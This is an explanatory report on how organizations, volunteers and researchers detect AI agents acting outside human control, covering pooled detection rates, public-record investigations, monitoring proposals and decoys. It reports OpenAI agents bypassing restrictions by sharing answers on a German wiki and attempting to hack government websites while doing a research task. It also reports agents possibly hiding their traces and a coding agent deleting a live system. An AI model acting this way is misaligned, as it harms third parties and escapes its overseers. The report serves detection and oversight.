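| Organizations taking part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
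|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of tasks** | 0.8% | 7.6% | 26.5% | 41.2% | 24.0% |

Three pieces of evidence may be enough, unless the missing piece is the one that explains the others. In the earlier invoice fraud, only the supplier could confirm that the new bank account wasn't its own.

Tasks that involve more organizations are harder to reconstruct. The order for bearings may leave records at seven organizations, and all seven would take part only 8% of the time. To reconstruct 90% of tasks that involve four organizations, the group would need 97% of organizations to join.

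Participants can also see part of a task without detecting a problem. If only one of the four steps looks suspicious, a participant sees that step 70% of the time, so a detector that catches 90% of the suspicious steps it sees would catch 63% overall. Missing participants reduce detection proportionally more when signals are weak. If six of the nine sellers pool their scores for the faulty purchasing agent, their detection rate is 26%, compared with 46% for all nine.

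In practice, organizations' decisions to join depend on one another. If businesses that deal with each other all joined or all stayed out, the chance of seeing part of a task and the chance of seeing all of it would both be 70%. Detection also depends on the size of the organizations that stay out. If the provider of 40% of agents doesn't join, the group can't fully reconstruct any of those agents' tasks, even if every other organization joins.

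### What outsiders found in public records

Some websites publish records of how they are used, such as a wiki's edit history or a link shortener's visitor counts. Anyone can read these records without permission from the organization that deployed the agents. In September 2026, volunteers used such records to find agent activity that OpenAI had not disclosed.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes the first find, an old German-language wiki where agents shared answers to a timed research task in about 18,000 posts. The wiki had previously received only 20 edits in a decade, so the change was obvious without a sophisticated detector.

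The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure cloud addresses, and researchers found related traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service. OpenAI acknowledged the event as a misalignment incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026).

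Volunteers kept finding more sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. The Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators, who tied the new sites to the wiki in several ways. Each clue has an innocent or at least a different explanation:

| Clue | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
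| **Matching text** | Identical strings on the wiki and on other sites at about the same time | Someone copied a public page |
| **Usernames** | "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone can choose that name |
| **The task** | Questions about cancer in Iowa on several sites | Two developers use the same test questions |
| **Network addresses** | Microsoft Azure | Many other companies rent Azure servers |

The clues are much stronger together, because an impostor or a coincidence would have to explain all of them. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. One researcher counted 18, and another group counted 23.

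Overlapping lists like these can give a rough estimate of how many sites remain unfound. If 12 sites appeared on both lists, the estimate would be:

total sites = 18 × 23 ÷ 12 ≈ 35

The two lists would contain 29 different sites, leaving about six to find. This estimate assumes that the searches were independent and every site was equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold here, because many investigators started from text on the same wiki and would all miss a site that shared none of that text. The number left to find could therefore be much higher.

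Public records can also expose bystanders' private information. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had logged agents' queries to an FBI crime database, including one user's access key. The wiki's investigators tried to remove personal details before publishing their data.

The investigations did get warnings to some victims. Hours after Reuters presented its findings to OpenAI, the man who hosts the German wiki received an unsigned email from the company about the incident. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener the agents had allegedly used, said OpenAI had contacted it too. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it prioritizes its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. That order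 is reasonable, but it means a small wiki's case will be among the last reviewed.

### How confident was Transluce?

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, worked with outside researchers to examine records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. In those records, Cable and colleagues found attempts to hack three public data providers. They linked two of the attempts, against Data USA and an Australian health agency, to the swarm on the German wiki based on shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI had confirmed that the swarm was its own. The records also showed thousands of similar requests, which fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity.

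They made no such direct link for the third target, a digital library at the University of New Mexico. They were also less confident about requests from November 2025, which were simpler than the later ones. None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, but the researchers could not rule out successful attempts that left no public record.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through the archive, including a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt.

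More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% used codes that matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark for web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018.

The match is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. They were probably answering a research question, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. The tag is weaker evidence of who ran them, because any software can add those three letters. The researchers could not explain some of the odd requests just before the hacking attempt, and said they would need the agents' reasoning text to do so.

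OpenAI has confirmed part of the wider activity on government websites. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says that OpenAI acknowledged visits to Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites. The company said its agents read only public information and did not log in to any SEC accounts. It was still investigating the Education Department case in late September.

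The evidence was weaker in Canada. On May 28 and June 9, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them were attempts to find or exploit a vulnerability. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. The use of the archive, the obscure subject and the timing all fit OpenAI's agents, but another developer's agents could have made the same requests on a similar test.

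OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

These investigations were slow. Transluce notified the Education Department 100 days after the attempt, and notified Canada about four months after the first requests there. Public records are therefore better for finding out what happened than for stopping it.

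Identifying the operator may become harder as more companies' agents appear in the same records. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two October cases in which the model and operator are unknown. For a third, it lists MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, but anyone can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so the model's name doesn't identify the operator.

An agent's account of itself can also be wrong. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced a group of agents to Tencent's cloud platform. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model, but the investigators think they were probably mistaken. The investigators relied instead on details of the environment where the agents' code ran.

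### Can open-source intelligence detect a loss of control?

In June 2026, before any of these discoveries, Bollinger and colleagues proposed a permanent, independent monitoring body to do this kind of work. It would use open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, to look for AI systems operating outside human control.

The proposal considers two threats. One is an agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources. The other is an agent that a company deploys legitimately but that goes beyond its intended role. The researchers consider the second more urgent because it needs no new capabilities. In their example, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

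The paper rates 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. They include:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcripts that users share** | High | High |
| **Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs** | High | High |
| **Network traffic to model providers** | Medium | High |
| **Plausible explanations that hide what an agent really did** | Medium | High |
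| **Unexpected connections, or copies on other servers** | Low, or high with regulators' access | High |
| **Public code and leaked keys** | High | Medium |
| **Constant activity at an inhuman pace** | Medium | Low |

The ratings draw on the researchers' interviews with experts, who considered an agent's output the most reliable behavioural sign and timing an unreliable one. They had the most confidence in watching network traffic to model providers, because an agent has to call its model at every step and a few cloud companies run most of the leading models.

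The September investigations give some support to these judgements. Trying to hack a government website to answer a question about school counsellors is clearly out of proportion to the task. But the investigators relied heavily on logs that unrelated websites happened to publish, and the 12 traces barely cover such logs.

Bollinger and colleagues admit that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents. They say that public information alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most revealing records are private. This weakens their claim that outsiders can monitor traffic to model providers without privileged access. They also say that cloud companies and API vendors are the ones who can see that traffic, so an independent monitor would probably need their cooperation.

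The experts also warned that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to delegate. Public traces would not reliably show this, but a deployer could look for it internally, for example by measuring how often reviewers reject the agent's work.

### What decoys can reveal

A decoy is a fake page, service or credential that honest visitors have no reason to use. It needs no cooperation from the agent's deployer or provider, so it can detect agents from organizations outside the group. It also produces few false alarms. If a decoy gets five visits a day from misbehaving agents and five from harmless search crawlers, half of its alerts are real, compared with 0.9% for the earlier group with 10 million sessions.

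Epoch AI's decoy service collected tens of thousands of requests from the agents probing its website, but Epoch couldn't tell from the requests whose agents they were.

Decoys can sometimes narrow down the source of agent activity. Researchers set up 20 websites that gave different content to different crawlers, then questioned chatbots to find out which crawlers supplied each one. Others have trained software to recognize the model behind a web agent from how the agent uses a site, after observing only a few sessions. Both methods can help identify a model or product, but they may not reveal who deployed it.

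Fake credentials are more precise. A marketplace could put a different fake password in each of its internal systems. If someone tried one, the marketplace would know which system the intruder had read. If the passwords were long and random, it could also send their hashes to other companies, which could then recognize attempts to use the passwords on their own services.

A decoy detects only the agents that find it, so it would miss the faulty purchasing agent, which uses only the marketplace's real services.

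### When no provider is watching

Suppose the manufacturer runs P-7 on its own computers, using an open-weight model. There is no model provider to notice harmful behaviour or close the account, and no cloud host to shut down the machine. If the manufacturer doesn't check P-7's reasoning text for warning signs, nobody else can.

Watching traffic to model providers wouldn't help detect P-7 either, because it never contacts one. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can observe less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. Hugging Face initially thought an open-weight model might have been behind its July intrusion. If that had been true and the operator had stayed silent, no provider would have had transcripts to compare with Hugging Face's evidence.

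But P-7 can't buy bearings without contacting the marketplace and a seller, and their records are the same whichever model P-7 uses. A monitoring group would therefore depend on decoys and receiving organizations to detect locally run agents. A marketplace could also require a credential naming a responsible company before accepting large orders. This would identify the manufacturer without revealing anything about its model.

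### When participants leave things out

Even organizations that take part can miss records. Anthropic's scan missed its fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing transcripts for outside review by METR, according to ITPro.

A participant can also limit what reviewers see. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded the agents' separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood Research says that OpenAI could also redact non-public information. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for some of these limits, and they don't show that it was dishonest. A monitoring group should publish the scope of each review so that readers don't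 assume nothing happened during periods the review didn't cover.

Deliberate falsification is worse than staying out. Suppose three of the nine sellers want to protect the faulty purchasing agent because it belongs to a valued customer:

| What the three sellers do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 46% |
| Stay out of the group | 26% |
| Report invented scores that look normal | 14% |

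If three of the nine sellers stay out, the other six can adjust their threshold, but if those three report invented scores instead, the group keeps using a threshold meant for nine honest sellers, and the false data adds only noise.

Comparing two organizations' records of the same events can reveal a record that was false or missing from the start, which signed logs can't do. If a seller leaves out 5% of its orders, an auditor who compares the seller's and marketplace's records of 100 random orders has a 99% chance of finding an omission. If the seller hides a single order out of 100,000, the same check has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The group would have to compare every order to catch that reliably, and even then it would fail if the marketplace did not take part or helped to hide the order.

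Agents may also conceal their coordination, though Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that investigators could not establish whether the agents had hidden the missing records intentionally.

### When many baselines shift at once

A model update can make thousands of harmless agents look abnormal on the same day. Suppose 40% of the group's 10 million daily sessions use the same provider's model, and an update raises their anomaly scores by one standard deviation. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate for those sessions rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. The group's false alarms rise from about 10,000 a day to 79,000, which makes any real attack that day much harder to find.

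Turning off alerts for the updated model would leave 40% of sessions unmonitored. The group could instead compare each agent with others on the same model, which removes the change they share. This works well when the update is harmless, but if the update makes every agent slightly more likely to exceed its authority, the comparison hides that too. The group therefore also needs a measure that it doesn't adjust after an update, such as how often agents break a spending limit.

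Model providers could make problems with an update much easier to detect by announcing it in advance and moving a small share of customers first. The group could then compare updated agents with those still on the old version, and tell deployers to delay the update if something looked wrong. If a provider outside the group gave no notice, members who recorded which model each agent used could still infer an update from a sudden rise in alerts across many deployers. The marketplace usually lacks that record, so it might mistake an update for a compromised shared tool.
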